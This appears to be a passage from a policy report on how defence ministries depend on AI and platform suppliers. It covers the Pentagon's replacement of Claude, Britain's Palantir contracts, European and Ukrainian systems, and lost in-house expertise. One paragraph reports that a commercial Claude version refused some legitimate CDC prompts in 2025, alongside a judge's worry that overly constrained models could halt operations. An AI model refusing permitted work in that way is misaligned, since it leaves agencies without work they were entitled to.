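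Michael reported that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. This is weak evidence against a large, lasting loss of performance, because Michael had written the memo that the Pentagon used to justify designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he gave no survey or test results. Users may also have been comparing a new version of ChatGPT with a Claude model that was months old, since an installed copy does not improve.

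Another official told Vincent that Claude could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents, connect the model to their inbox or call it from other software. Those limits would have slowed Claude down too, so the missing features seem to have mattered more to this official than which company made the model.

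The financial cost is not publicly known. A full account would include Palantir's engineering work, the Pentagon's tests, staff retraining and any period when the forces paid for two models at once. It would also include other contractors' expenses, which would appear in the Pentagon's budget only if they passed them on. Trade associations told Lin's court that the ban had disrupted their members' work and forced some to re-engineer products they sold to the government. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model to serve the US Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

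### Why the model could go while the platform stayed

The Pentagon replaced Claude but kept Palantir's Maven, with its data connections, ontology and trained users. Developers had to change the parts of Maven that sent requests to the model and used its answers. If the Pentagon had left Palantir instead, it would have had to rebuild those connections and retrain most of those users.

The military could also keep using its copy of Claude while engineers prepared the replacement. Anthropic had delivered a finished model to the Pentagon or its contractor, and after delivery the company could not change the model, turn it off or read the prompts. An update meant installing a different model. If the model had run on the supplier's own computers, the supplier could have cut the Pentagon off in a day.

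General-purpose models are also closer substitutes for one another than platforms are. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok can all summarise a report from written instructions, and their makers had already spent billions developing them for other customers. No rival had a ready-made copy of Maven's connections and workflows.

Stanley estimated that buying and approving software could take the Pentagon 18 months. The replacement models must have had a head start, reused earlier approvals or gone through a faster procedure. The Pentagon could therefore make security approval less of an obstacle when its leaders wanted to, at least for a few well-known companies.

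The change of supplier may have left the Pentagon more dependent on Palantir. Palantir's engineers knew where Maven used Claude, so the Pentagon needed them to remove Claude. A platform that can run several models gives a ministry more bargaining power over the companies that make the models, but not over the company that owns the platform. That company may become more useful to the ministry each time it handles such a change.

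### Two designations and two court rulings

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a different court reviewed his use of each. Lin's court in California reviewed his use of a law on buying national security systems, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed his use of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

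On 26 March, in *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, so the migration could continue. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

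The Pentagon's argument changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to installed models, the government argued that the company might tamper with a future version. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

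The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that the models' unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic might be enough to justify the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

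Those two judges formed the majority in the 2–1 ruling against Anthropic on 25 September. They found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

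A model could refuse a request on its own, so Katsas's concern applies even if Anthropic has no remote access. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the Pentagon used a different version with fewer restrictions. The incident makes the risk plausible, but testing for refusals would have been less drastic than banning the company.

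On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

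### What the supplier and the state could do to each other

Anthropic could limit the Pentagon only through its contract. It had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not see what the military did with Claude. The policy still mattered, because the Pentagon had accepted it for about two years and considered the remaining restrictions serious enough to change suppliers. The Pentagon's reliance on a single model made that change slower and riskier. Michael later said this reliance was a mistake even apart from the dispute, since any one company might fall behind its competitors.

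Anthropic's bargaining power would have lasted only as long as the Pentagon needed to replace it. That period, seven months, is long during a war but short compared with the two-year agreement. A supplier that takes three years to replace could demand much more. Anthropic was defending a restriction on use rather than asking for a higher price, so the dispute is only a partial example of what economists call hold-up.

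The state had much broader powers. Ending the contracts would have deprived Anthropic of only the Pentagon's business, but Hegseth's order to contractors also threatened its sales to companies that worked for the military. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full measures would eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that its federal contracts were still in place. Lin attributed this to the injunction, which had stopped most of the measures from taking effect.

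According to economic theory, a state that treats suppliers this way will later pay higher prices or get less investment. The technology trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increased uncertainty for contractors. Major AI companies have shown little sign of being deterred so far, since three were willing to take Anthropic's place. Smaller firms may react differently because they would find it harder to survive a similar ban or pay for months of litigation.

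### Why another change might take more or less time

The war with Iran began just after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban, according to Fortune (2026). The war could have slowed the migration, because commanders would not want to lose a working tool mid-campaign. It could also have sped it up by bringing more money, staff and quick approvals. Without knowing which effect was larger, nobody can infer how long the same change would take in peacetime.

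Politics probably made the migration faster. The president had ordered it publicly, so officials had a strong reason to meet the deadline and call the result a success. Yet the administration did not fully agree on its policy. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban in early September after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Some offices may have delayed expensive changes, hoping for a settlement.

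The most important condition was that the United States had three other companies with suitable models. A ministry might have no alternative if it used a model trained for one unusual sensor, or if it refused to depend on foreign suppliers and had no comparable company at home. The supplier had also offered to help with the transition. A bankrupt firm, or one that really was hostile, might not help.

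The Pentagon may not have stopped using all of Anthropic's products, either. In April the company gave government partners access to a new model, Mythos, for cybersecurity. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. If the agency kept using Mythos, the Pentagon spent the seven months removing Claude from most military work but kept a product that it had not found a way to replace or did not want to give up.

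## How ministries that build differ from those that buy

Most ministries have fewer domestic AI companies to choose from than the Pentagon had when it replaced Claude. They can build a system themselves, pay domestic companies to build one, or buy one from abroad, usually from the United States. Five systems show how much the results can differ.

| System | Who owns the code and data model | Who can update it | Who could replace it | Cost in time and performance |
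|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Palantir platform | Palantir owns the software and the ministry controls its data; the ontology's owner is not public | Palantir, with the ministry's consent | Another firm, after a rebuild | £240.6 million for three years; no published test results |
| NATO's version of Maven | Probably Palantir | Palantir | Another firm, at unknown cost | Six months to buy; price not announced |
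| France's ARTEMIS.IA | Unclear how the state and its French suppliers divide the rights | A French joint venture | Possibly other French firms | About five years from launch to full-scale contract |
| Ukraine's Delta | The defence ministry | The ministry's developers | The ministry | Years of volunteer and state work; total cost unknown |
| The US Army's DCGS-A | A mixture of Army and contractor software | The Army and its contractors | The Army, which later turned to Palantir | Billions of dollars and poor test results |

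### Britain's agreements with Palantir

Britain's first enterprise agreement with Palantir was worth £75 million and ran from December 2022 to November 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement* (2023). The second is worth £240.6 million and runs from April 2026 to March 2029. The ministry awarded it without competition and explained why in its notice *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025).

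The yearly value has therefore risen from £25 million to about £80 million. One member of Parliament accused Palantir of "hiking up the price", but the new agreement may cover more users and products, and neither notice gives a unit price. The published values may also understate earlier spending. *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the ministry spent £186 million on Palantir over the past decade in addition to its published contracts. If some of that money went on software between 2022 and 2025, the real increase is smaller.

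In the notice, the ministry said that only Palantir could license and fully support the software it already used. Another supplier would have to rebuild the underlying architecture, get new security approvals and retrain staff, which would disrupt operations already under way. Such difficulties are grounds for a direct award under British law, so a ministry can use its dependence on a supplier as a legal reason to renew without competition. That may be the right choice during an operation, but the ministry will be able to give the same reason in 2029 unless it makes leaving easier before then. The notice doesn't include an estimate of what leaving would cost, so outsiders can't compare it with the price of staying, as they could for Microsoft using NAVSEA's figures.

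Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told the Commons in February 2026 that the ministry's data would stay in Britain and under its control, and that Palantir could change nothing without the ministry's consent. When two members asked about an exit strategy, Pollard replied that the ministry took vendor lock-in seriously, kept all contracts under review and wanted more British AI suppliers, but he did not describe a plan for leaving (Hansard, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026). The Ministry of Defence (2026) added in a written answer that its contract prevents Palantir from shutting the system down on its own.

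These promises have some value. Because the ministry controls the computers that run the software, Palantir probably could not cut off its access as quickly as a firm that runs everything on its own servers could. But a contract can only make a shutdown unlawful, and the ministry would still need updates and engineers from a supplier it had fallen out with. Lord Fox, a Liberal Democrat peer, said, according to Hansard, that even if the data stay under British protection, Palantir will have the skill to develop new ways to use them for AI.

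"Sovereign" has several meanings in these debates. Sylvia's *Public–Private Relationships in European Defence Tech* lists eight that officials may intend, including physical location, legal authority, uninterrupted availability and commercial flexibility. British ministers have said a lot about where the data are and who controls access to them, but very little about the freedom to change supplier.

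Britain also expects benefits beyond the software. Under a partnership signed in September 2025, Palantir is to invest up to £1.5 billion in the country and create up to 350 jobs, according to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*. The two sides will also look for defence work worth up to £750 million over five years, though that sum is not a commitment. The promised jobs give ministers another reason to keep working with Palantir.

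*Revealed* (Amin and Geoghegan, 2026), drawing on freedom of information requests, reports that Palantir also led a review of how the ministry buys software and presented the results to Pollard in February 2026. The review recommended cutting paperwork and expanding existing contracts without fresh competition. The ministry rejected only one of the 35 recommendations outright. It is risky for a ministry to take advice on competition from a firm that has just won a contract without competing for it, although a large supplier does know where the process gets stuck and some of its advice may be good.

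The agreement's text could settle several of these questions. British law gives a department 90 days to publish a contract or explain why it is withholding the text. In its January 2026 notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement*, the Ministry of Defence instead offered a redacted copy on request, and Amin reports that an official later blamed an "admin error". The ministry then promised to publish the contract "imminently", but had not done so by 12 November.

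Political pressure is growing. In June a Commons committee called Palantir's role in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to Reuters' *UK lawmakers call Palantir's role in public sector an unacceptable weakness* (2026). It urged the government to use a break clause, but the clause is in Palantir's £330 million health service contract, not its defence contract.

### What CSIS would add to British contracts

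The ministry's standard contract conditions cover patents, designs and technical documents. CSIS found that they do not cover what an AI system depends on, such as training data, model weights and configuration files. CSIS proposes new standard clauses for each.

Under the proposals, a neutral third party would hold copies of the weights, data and configuration in escrow, and the ministry could recover them if the supplier failed or refused access. The ministry would also have step-in rights, which would allow it to take over the service or appoint someone else to run it. The contract would name a successor and set a minimum notice period before the supplier could withdraw or materially change the service. The supplier would have to provide export tools and disclose the outside models and components it used and the countries where the system ran.

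Britain's own list of obstacles to leaving Palantir includes the rebuild, new security approvals and retraining staff. Export tools and documentation would make the rebuild cheaper, but they would help less with the approvals and hardly at all with retraining, so a ministry with every clause CSIS proposes could still face a long transition. Because models become outdated, escrow would work only if the supplier deposited each new release and someone at the ministry checked that the copy worked.

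CSIS therefore recommends building skills alongside the clauses, through basic AI training for all procurement officers, specialist training for those who run riskier programmes, and a permanent version of the AI Model Arena. It does not estimate what suppliers would charge for the extra rights. No one has tried the whole package, although the government directed departments in March 2026 to prioritise British AI suppliers.

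### NATO's purchase and France's programme

NATO signed a contract for its version of Maven in March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed. The software went to Allied Command Operations, which is responsible for the alliance's military operations and planned to start using it within 30 days. NATO described the purchase as one of the fastest in its history but did not announce the price.

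It could move so quickly because the United States had already spent eight years developing and using Maven. A shared platform also makes it easier for allies to exchange targets and plans with American forces, which makes it harder for any one member to leave. Britain's notice lists lost interoperability with NATO and other allies among the drawbacks of changing supplier, and that loss grows whenever another country joins, as Poland did in November 2026.

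France took a different approach in 2017, when its procurement agency launched ARTEMIS.IA, a platform for analysing large amounts of military data. Several French companies competed in the early phases. Thales and Atos then formed a joint venture, Athea, which won the contract for the full-scale version in 2022. France took about five years to reach that contract, although NATO's six months exclude the years of American work that came before.

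Using domestic companies protects France from a foreign government's decisions, but not from the risks of having one supplier. Atos nearly collapsed financially in 2024, and the French state had to intervene to protect the company's most sensitive businesses. An army that depends on a struggling domestic firm may find it harder to bargain, because the government would be reluctant to let the firm fail.

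France set up AMIAD, an AI agency inside the defence ministry, in 2024, with a planned budget of about €300 million a year. Its engineers and researchers develop models for the forces, which should also help the ministry specify and judge what it buys. The ministry still uses outside suppliers for hardware and models. It chose the telecoms company Orange and the American firm Hewlett Packard Enterprise to supply its classified supercomputer, and in January 2026 it announced a framework agreement for models from Mistral, a French AI company.

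A French intelligence agency made the opposite choice and extended its contract with Palantir in December 2025, according to a Le Monde report that Sylvia cites. France has spent years building an alternative for its armed forces, but the agency evidently still finds it hard to do without the American product. The agency and the armed forces have different needs, and there is no public comparison of how well ARTEMIS.IA and Palantir's software perform on the same data.

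### Germany and Switzerland

The German armed forces were examining 30 companies' products for analysing battlefield data in September 2026 and planned to introduce an alternative to Palantir in 2027, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026). The number of companies suggests that a market exists, though demonstrating a product is much easier than running a platform for a whole army. Sylvia notes that smaller European firms point to Palantir's American links to market themselves as a local alternative, with varying success. A German platform would remove the foreign government from the relationship, but its maker could still own the ontology and raise prices up to the point where switching became cheaper.

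Swiss army experts considered working with Palantir five times and turned it down each time. In three cases the reason was a lack of control over data, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss army rejected US tech firm Palantir on five occasions*, which reported the findings of the magazine Republik and the research collective WAV in October 2026. An internal report had also warned of a possible loss of national sovereignty. While still considering Palantir, the experts worried that the army might need the company's specialists permanently on site, according to TechRepublic's *UK Urged to Review Palantir Contracts*. This is the know-how problem that Williamson identified.

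According to Swissinfo's *Why Palantir is becoming a risky bet for Switzerland*, Palantir executives rejected the main criticism, telling the Swiss journalists that fears of data reaching the United States were unfounded and that customers always keep full control. The company also went to court to demand a counterstatement to Republik's coverage. Kurz (2026) reports in *„Die Republik“ setzt sich gegen Palantir durch* that the court found the magazine's account of the facts largely correct. The ruling supports the reporting on what the Swiss experts thought, but it does not establish that their fears about the software were right.

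Switzerland has not banned the company. Its defence department has made no decision in principle, and the Green Party has submitted a parliamentary initiative to prohibit such contracts with foreign providers.

The Swiss army rejected Palantir and still has to run its own systems. It plans to separate the computing it needs for operations from its other IT by 2032, at a cost of more than 100 million francs. Federal auditors found several weaknesses in the project in July 2026 and told the department to be more precise about its benefits, planning and responsibilities, according to Netzwoche's *EFK sieht Mängel bei der Entflechtung der Armee-IT* (2026).

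### An American system that disappointed its users

The US Army once tried to direct the development of its own intelligence platform. The Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A) was supposed to combine intelligence from many sources for analysts, much as Maven does now. Army officials decided what it should contain, and large defence contractors did much of the programming.

Analysts in Afghanistan complained that DCGS-A was slow, crashed often and was hard to learn, and some units asked for Palantir's software instead. In 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, then the senior American intelligence officer there, sent an urgent request for better tools. Two years later the Army's own testers judged DCGS-A effective only with significant limitations, unsuitable for use in the field and unable to survive cyberattack.

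The Army nevertheless planned to develop a second version in the same way. In December 2015 it invited bids only for development work, so companies could not offer a finished product. Palantir sued in 2016, citing a 1994 law that requires agencies to find out whether a commercial product could meet their needs, with modifications if necessary, before they pay for a new one.

On 31 October 2016 Judge Marian Blank Horn of the US Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Army had not properly done so. She barred it from awarding the contract until it had, and an appeals court upheld her decision in 2018. She did not find that Palantir's product was better, and did not order the Army to buy it. The Army then tested products from Palantir and Raytheon, and chose Palantir's in 2019.

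Horn's ruling corrected a failure by the Army, which had been about to spend heavily on development without seriously checking what was already for sale. But the law requires an agency to check only whether a suitable commercial product exists. The agency can comply fully without considering what it would cost to stop using that product ten years later, or whether the seller's customary licence will let anyone else maintain it.

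DCGS-A is weak evidence that governments cannot build software, because the Army bought it much as it would buy a vehicle, through long development contracts with established defence firms. Users' complaints took years to have much effect. Ukraine's experience suggests that how a ministry organises the work may matter more than who employs the programmers.

### Ukraine's Delta and the systems beneath it

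Delta is a digital map on which Ukrainian units share drone video, reports and enemy positions. It grew out of the work of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group formed after Russia's first invasion in 2014, and the defence ministry later took over development. Developers worked closely with soldiers and could fix a problem without negotiating a contract change. The government formally approved Delta in February 2023, and in 2025 the ministry reported that it had introduced the system at every level of the forces.

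Ukraine is in a strong position on the first three of the four questions, because the ministry owns Delta, updates it and could commission a successor. Delta's performance is harder to judge, because most public accounts come from the Ukrainian government, which has good reasons to praise the system and hide its faults from Russia.

Ukraine still depends on foreign companies for the infrastructure Delta runs on and for some of the software used alongside it. The 2023 decision allowed the ministry to host Delta in clouds abroad, where Russian missiles cannot hit the servers. Many units at the front connect to it through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukrainian forces also use Palantir's software, and in January 2026 the country launched a secure environment, built with Palantir, where developers can train AI models on battlefield data.

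Starlink is the hardest of these to replace. Ukraine could move Delta to another cloud with some effort, but no other company could quickly provide as many satellites and cheap terminals. In February 2026 SpaceX worked with the Ukrainian ministry to block unregistered terminals, which cut off many Russian units using the service. This helped Ukraine a great deal, but SpaceX could do it only because it controls which terminals may connect, including Ukraine's.

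### What a foreign supplier adds

A ministry that buys from abroad has to deal with a second government, which can affect the contract in several ways.

Export controls may require a licence for the product, for later updates and for help from the supplier's engineers. Under the American rules for military technology, a customer also needs permission to transfer what it bought to a third country. The British ministry's AI directive tells officials to assess such controls. CSIS warns that delay could leave Britain with systems that it cannot exit and that are subject to these controls.

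The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that a cloud or communications provider controls, even if the data are in another country. Keeping data in Britain therefore does not fully protect them. Protection also depends on whether the American company can access the data, so the ministry's control over the underlying systems may matter more than where the data are stored.

Governments can apply political pressure without relying on a law. A Swiss government report summarised by the European Audiovisual Observatory found that states are increasingly willing to exert pressure through access to the digital technologies they control. The ban on Claude suggests a less direct risk. An allied ministry using an American platform that included Claude could have lost the model over a dispute in which the ministry had no part. Under the disclosure clause that CSIS proposes, the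 ministry would at least know that the platform included Claude.

How serious these risks are depends partly on how often suppliers or their governments have really interrupted a service.

| Date | Interruption | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Musk ordered Starlink coverage cut near Kherson during a Ukrainian offensive | Reported by Reuters in 2025 from unnamed sources; SpaceX called the report inaccurate |
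| October 2022 | About 1,300 Ukrainian Starlink terminals lost service over unpaid fees | Reported by CNN from unnamed sources |
| March 2025 | The United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and its access to some commercial satellite images, for about a week | Confirmed by American officials |
| July 2025 | Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, including at the Ukrainian front | Confirmed by SpaceX, which blamed a software fault |
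| September 2025 | Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians | Confirmed by Microsoft |

The confirmed cases had different causes. In March 2025 a government was pressuring an ally, in July a software fault brought the system down, and in September a company was enforcing its terms of use. A domestic supplier would have protected Ukraine from the first, but could just as easily have had a software fault.

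A refusal to extend a service can matter as much as an interruption. In 2022 Musk declined a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He later said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. Ukraine lost no existing service, but a private company had in effect ruled out a military operation.

Other dangers are feared but have not been shown to have occurred. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink during talks over Ukraine's minerals. Musk denied the report, and the service continued. Palantir is not publicly known to have shut down an allied army's platform or passed its data to Washington. That is somewhat reassuring, but the record covers few years and few countries, and a secret transfer would be hard to discover. A ministry should also care about threats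 that nobody carries out, since a government that fears losing a service may change its policy.

### Why the comparison is weak evidence

Ukraine's experience favors building and DCGS-A favors buying, but neither case is enough to show what ministries should do. The countries differed in many ways before they chose, and those differences may explain both the choice and the result.

In 2024 Simona Soare of Lancaster University gave evidence to the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee for *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2024). She said her team estimated that Britain was investing nearly £1 billion in defence AI, about twice as much as France or Germany. The estimate predates AMIAD, France's defence AI agency. If it was roughly right, Britain's reliance on Palantir did not come from spending less than its neighbours.

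A ministry's choice also depends on its domestic industry. Soare described a British AI sector of fewer than 3,500 companies, most of them small, in which only about one start-up in five or six survived four years. A ministry might reasonably prefer a large foreign supplier to a local one that could fail before the contract ends. France had Thales and Atos, so it could choose a domestic platform more easily, and it might have depended less on American software even without ARTEMIS.IA.

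Soare told the committee that Ukraine's policymakers were learning quickly because they had to. In wartime, soldiers test software every day, volunteers work for little or no pay, and officials accept risks that a peacetime ministry would spend months reviewing. Switzerland is neutral and at peace, so it can turn down a supplier five times with little noticeable loss.

The public record is uneven as well. DCGS-A looks worse than the other systems partly because American testers, soldiers and judges described its faults in public. ARTEMIS.IA may have had similar problems that nobody documented publicly. Britain has not published its contract, and NATO has not announced what it paid.

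A fairer test would compare a built system with a bought one in similar units using the same data, and then make each unit change supplier. Germany could run at least the first half of this test. If it introduces its alternative to Maven in 2027, German staff will join allies who use Maven in NATO exercises, and the alliance could measure how quickly and accurately each group works.

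## What long software contracts do to a ministry's own skills

There is fairly good evidence that ministries rent software because they lack the skills to build their own, but much less evidence that years of renting cause the lack of skills. A long contract can quickly improve a ministry's ability to operate a system, though changing or replacing the system tends to get harder. The ability to specify and judge software seems to depend more on whether the ministry keeps its experts than on the contract. In 2025 the Pentagon lost many of its experts for reasons unrelated to software contracts.

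### How a contract can weaken or build skills

Suppose an army employs ten engineers who connect data feeds to its targeting platform. The army then contracts this work out to the vendor, which can do it faster. The engineers now mostly attend progress meetings, so they lose practice, as mechanics in the Army's tank depots did. Some look for more interesting jobs. If a fifth of them leave each year and the army hires nobody, about three remain after five years and one after ten.

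The army must then write a requirement for the next contract. Three engineers might manage this, but one probably could not, so the army asks the vendor's engineers for help. The vendor's engineers describe, perhaps honestly, the system they know, which only their firm sells. Renewal is also the safer recommendation for an official, who will be blamed for recommending a change that goes wrong.

Each step is plausible, but the evidence for the steps comes from different organisations, so it does not show the whole sequence happening in any one of them.

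The same contract could also leave the army more skilled. The vendor can supply specialists at once, while the army might need many months to hire and vet its own. Several years of stable funding make it worthwhile to train users properly. The ten engineers, relieved of routine work, could build test sets, check each new release and rehearse a move to another supplier. But someone has to assign them these tasks and defend their posts when the budget office sees a contractor doing their old jobs.

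| Ability | How a long contract can raise it | How a long contract can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| To specify | Staff learn from each order what to ask for in the next | The vendor proposes new features and staff stop writing requirements |
| To judge | Staff freed from routine work can test the product | The ministry cuts those staff or accepts the vendor's own measurements |
| To operate | Specialists and training arrive quickly | Units come to need the vendor's engineers on site |
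| To change | Engineers who know the system well can adapt it faster | Only the vendor's engineers know how it works |
| To replace | The ministry has time to document the system and prepare a rival | Data feeds and habits accumulate, and nobody runs a competition for years |

### The American staff cuts of 2025

The Pentagon's civilian workforce fell from 793,155 people to 714,780 during 2025, or by 9.9 per cent, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reports another GAO count, which shows a loss of 82,940 people, or 10.7 per cent, between December 2024 and January 2026. GAO's counts can differ because only some include staff in unpaid status.

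These net figures understate the loss of experience. According to Defense One, about 110,000 people left within a year and the Pentagon hired some 30,000, but a new employee does not immediately replace someone who knew the work.

Most of the reduction came from two policies. The Pentagon approved about 53,200 deferred resignations, in which employees agreed to leave and were generally on paid leave until their departure date. It also froze hiring, and hired about 59,500 fewer people than in recent years. GAO interviewed officials from 12 Pentagon organisations. Officials from eight reported benefits, such as a better structure, and officials from nine reported problems, including lost institutional knowledge.

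The cuts reached the small teams that knew most about software. The Defense Digital Service, a team of Pentagon technologists, had built tools for the withdrawal from Afghanistan and for military aid to Ukraine. All 14 of its staff decided to leave in spring 2025, according to Newsmax (2025), which cited Politico. Eleven took deferred resignation, and the other three, including the director, Jennifer Hay, also left. Hay said they had expected the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to call on them, but it never did. The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE* also attributes the departures to the conflict with DOGE, not to any contract.

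The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, took over the group's work while it was losing senior people of its own. Those who had left by May 2025 included the officials responsible for acquisition, data analysis and advanced command systems, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*. The office did not say how many people had left in total. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* reports that the office also abolished the chief technology officer post and the directorate under it.

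Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that moving the office under the Pentagon's technology chief let it work much more quickly. The office may well deliver tools faster, but that would not show whether its staff can still judge them.

None of these workforce counts or audits compares similar organisations with long and short contracts, so none isolates the effect of contract length. The Pentagon would struggle to make that comparison itself. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI staff or the posts that needed AI skills. The Pentagon planned to label the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026, but as of September 2025 it had given GAO no further update. Without those labels, nobody can tell whether AI specialists left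 at a higher rate than other staff, or whether offices with large software contracts lost more of them.

Contracts may still have contributed indirectly to the cuts. A manager who has to cut posts might cut those of engineers whose work a vendor seems able to do. The cuts could also make existing contracts harder to leave, because fewer people would be left to plan a move.

Some of the armed forces are now rebuilding their civilian workforce. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force, Space Force Seek 6,000 Civilian Hires* reports that the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, wants to fill more than 6,000 civilian posts in fiscal 2027 if it gets approval. The Space Force's largest buying command, which the cuts hit especially hard, aims to hire 100 people a month.

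### Pay and vacancies in Britain

Britain's Ministry of Defence was short of digital skills before it signed its first enterprise agreement with Palantir in December 2022. Earlier that year the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found that the ministry could not match private-sector pay and that technologists thought its hiring and security clearance took too long. By June 2022 the ministry had filled 42 of 151 high-priority technical posts, according to Civil Service World's *MoD digital plan 'hampered by skills gaps and ageing tech'*. It intended to fill such roles with a mix of employees and contractors.

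The Palantir agreement therefore cannot have caused the original shortage, though earlier contracts with Palantir or other firms might have contributed. Contracting also gets around the pay gap, because a vendor can pay its engineers the market rate and include the cost in its fee. While the contract lasts, the ministry can use engineers it could not have hired.

In February 2024 the ministry had 925 vacant digital posts, or 27.5 per cent of its civilian digital workforce, according to Hansard. It was not necessarily trying to fill them all. Government departments had promised to get such vacancies below 10 per cent by 2025, and the ministry had begun paying a special allowance to attract specialists. An NAO report quoted by The Stack counted 116 significant skills shortages across the armed forces and the ministry in March 2024. The problem areas included digital and commercial work, so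 the ministry was short of people to buy software as well as to write it.

More recent official figures contain little information about contractors. According to Hansard, the ministry had 1,020 civil servants on fixed-term contracts in November 2025, about 2 per cent of the total. Consultants are not civil servants, so this figure excludes them and would not show a growing reliance on outside engineers.

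Another minister told Parliament that the ministry also has to cut the cost of its civil service by at least 10 per cent by 2030 (Hansard). Yet the government wants one in ten civil servants to work in digital roles by the same year. Across the whole civil service, 5.2 per cent worked in digital roles in October 2025, up from 4.9 per cent in April, according to *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026). The ministry could meet both targets by protecting digital posts and cutting others. If it cuts all posts evenly, it will probably depend more on vendors, however long their contracts are.

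### Learning to write requirements

Maven's history shows that a buyer can become more skilled while paying a vendor to do the work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases, four of them by the Pentagon. Officials at NGA, which runs the part of Maven that analyses imagery, said the Pentagon had first paid for it without well-defined requirements because it wanted results quickly. They then found they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries they needed.

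The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) wrote more precise requirements into later contracts and added measures of how well a model must perform. It also brought computer scientists, testers, security experts and product managers into purchasing decisions. NGA learned to do this over a series of contracts, using each new one to correct problems in the last. Under a single ten-year contract, it would have had to persuade the vendor to accept stricter terms halfway through.

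GAO found that vendors sometimes offered AI to agencies that had not asked for any. A civilian agency that bought software for tracking building maintenance received a chatbot as an extra. Such offers bring new features quickly, but the agency may have no contract terms covering the AI, which raises the risk of unexpected costs and of drift. An enterprise agreement makes it even easier to accept an extra product.

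Britain has used outside help at a still earlier stage. Pollard (2025), in *Military Intelligence*, told Parliament that the ministry was using outside advisers on short-term contracts to help prepare and plan its Digital Targeting Web, a network meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons. This is sensible if the ministry lacks the expertise and the advisers cannot later bid to build the network. Advisers who can bid may shape the requirement around what they sell.

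Good guidance would let new staff use what earlier buyers had learned. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023) found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, and the Army, Navy and Air Force had none of their own. By May 2025 the Pentagon's small AI office had drafted a framework for AI purchasing decisions, but the three much larger services were still waiting for it to finish its strategy before completing their own guidance. The office had just lost its acting head of acquisition, but the work was late long before that.

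By 2026 the Pentagon still did not require its buyers to record what they had learned. Officials at every agency in GAO's study said they had been left to work out for themselves how to buy AI. Maven's staff can explain why early contracts failed, but if they leave before writing this down, the next programme may repeat their mistakes. The Pentagon agreed to start collecting such lessons.

### Judging what a vendor offers

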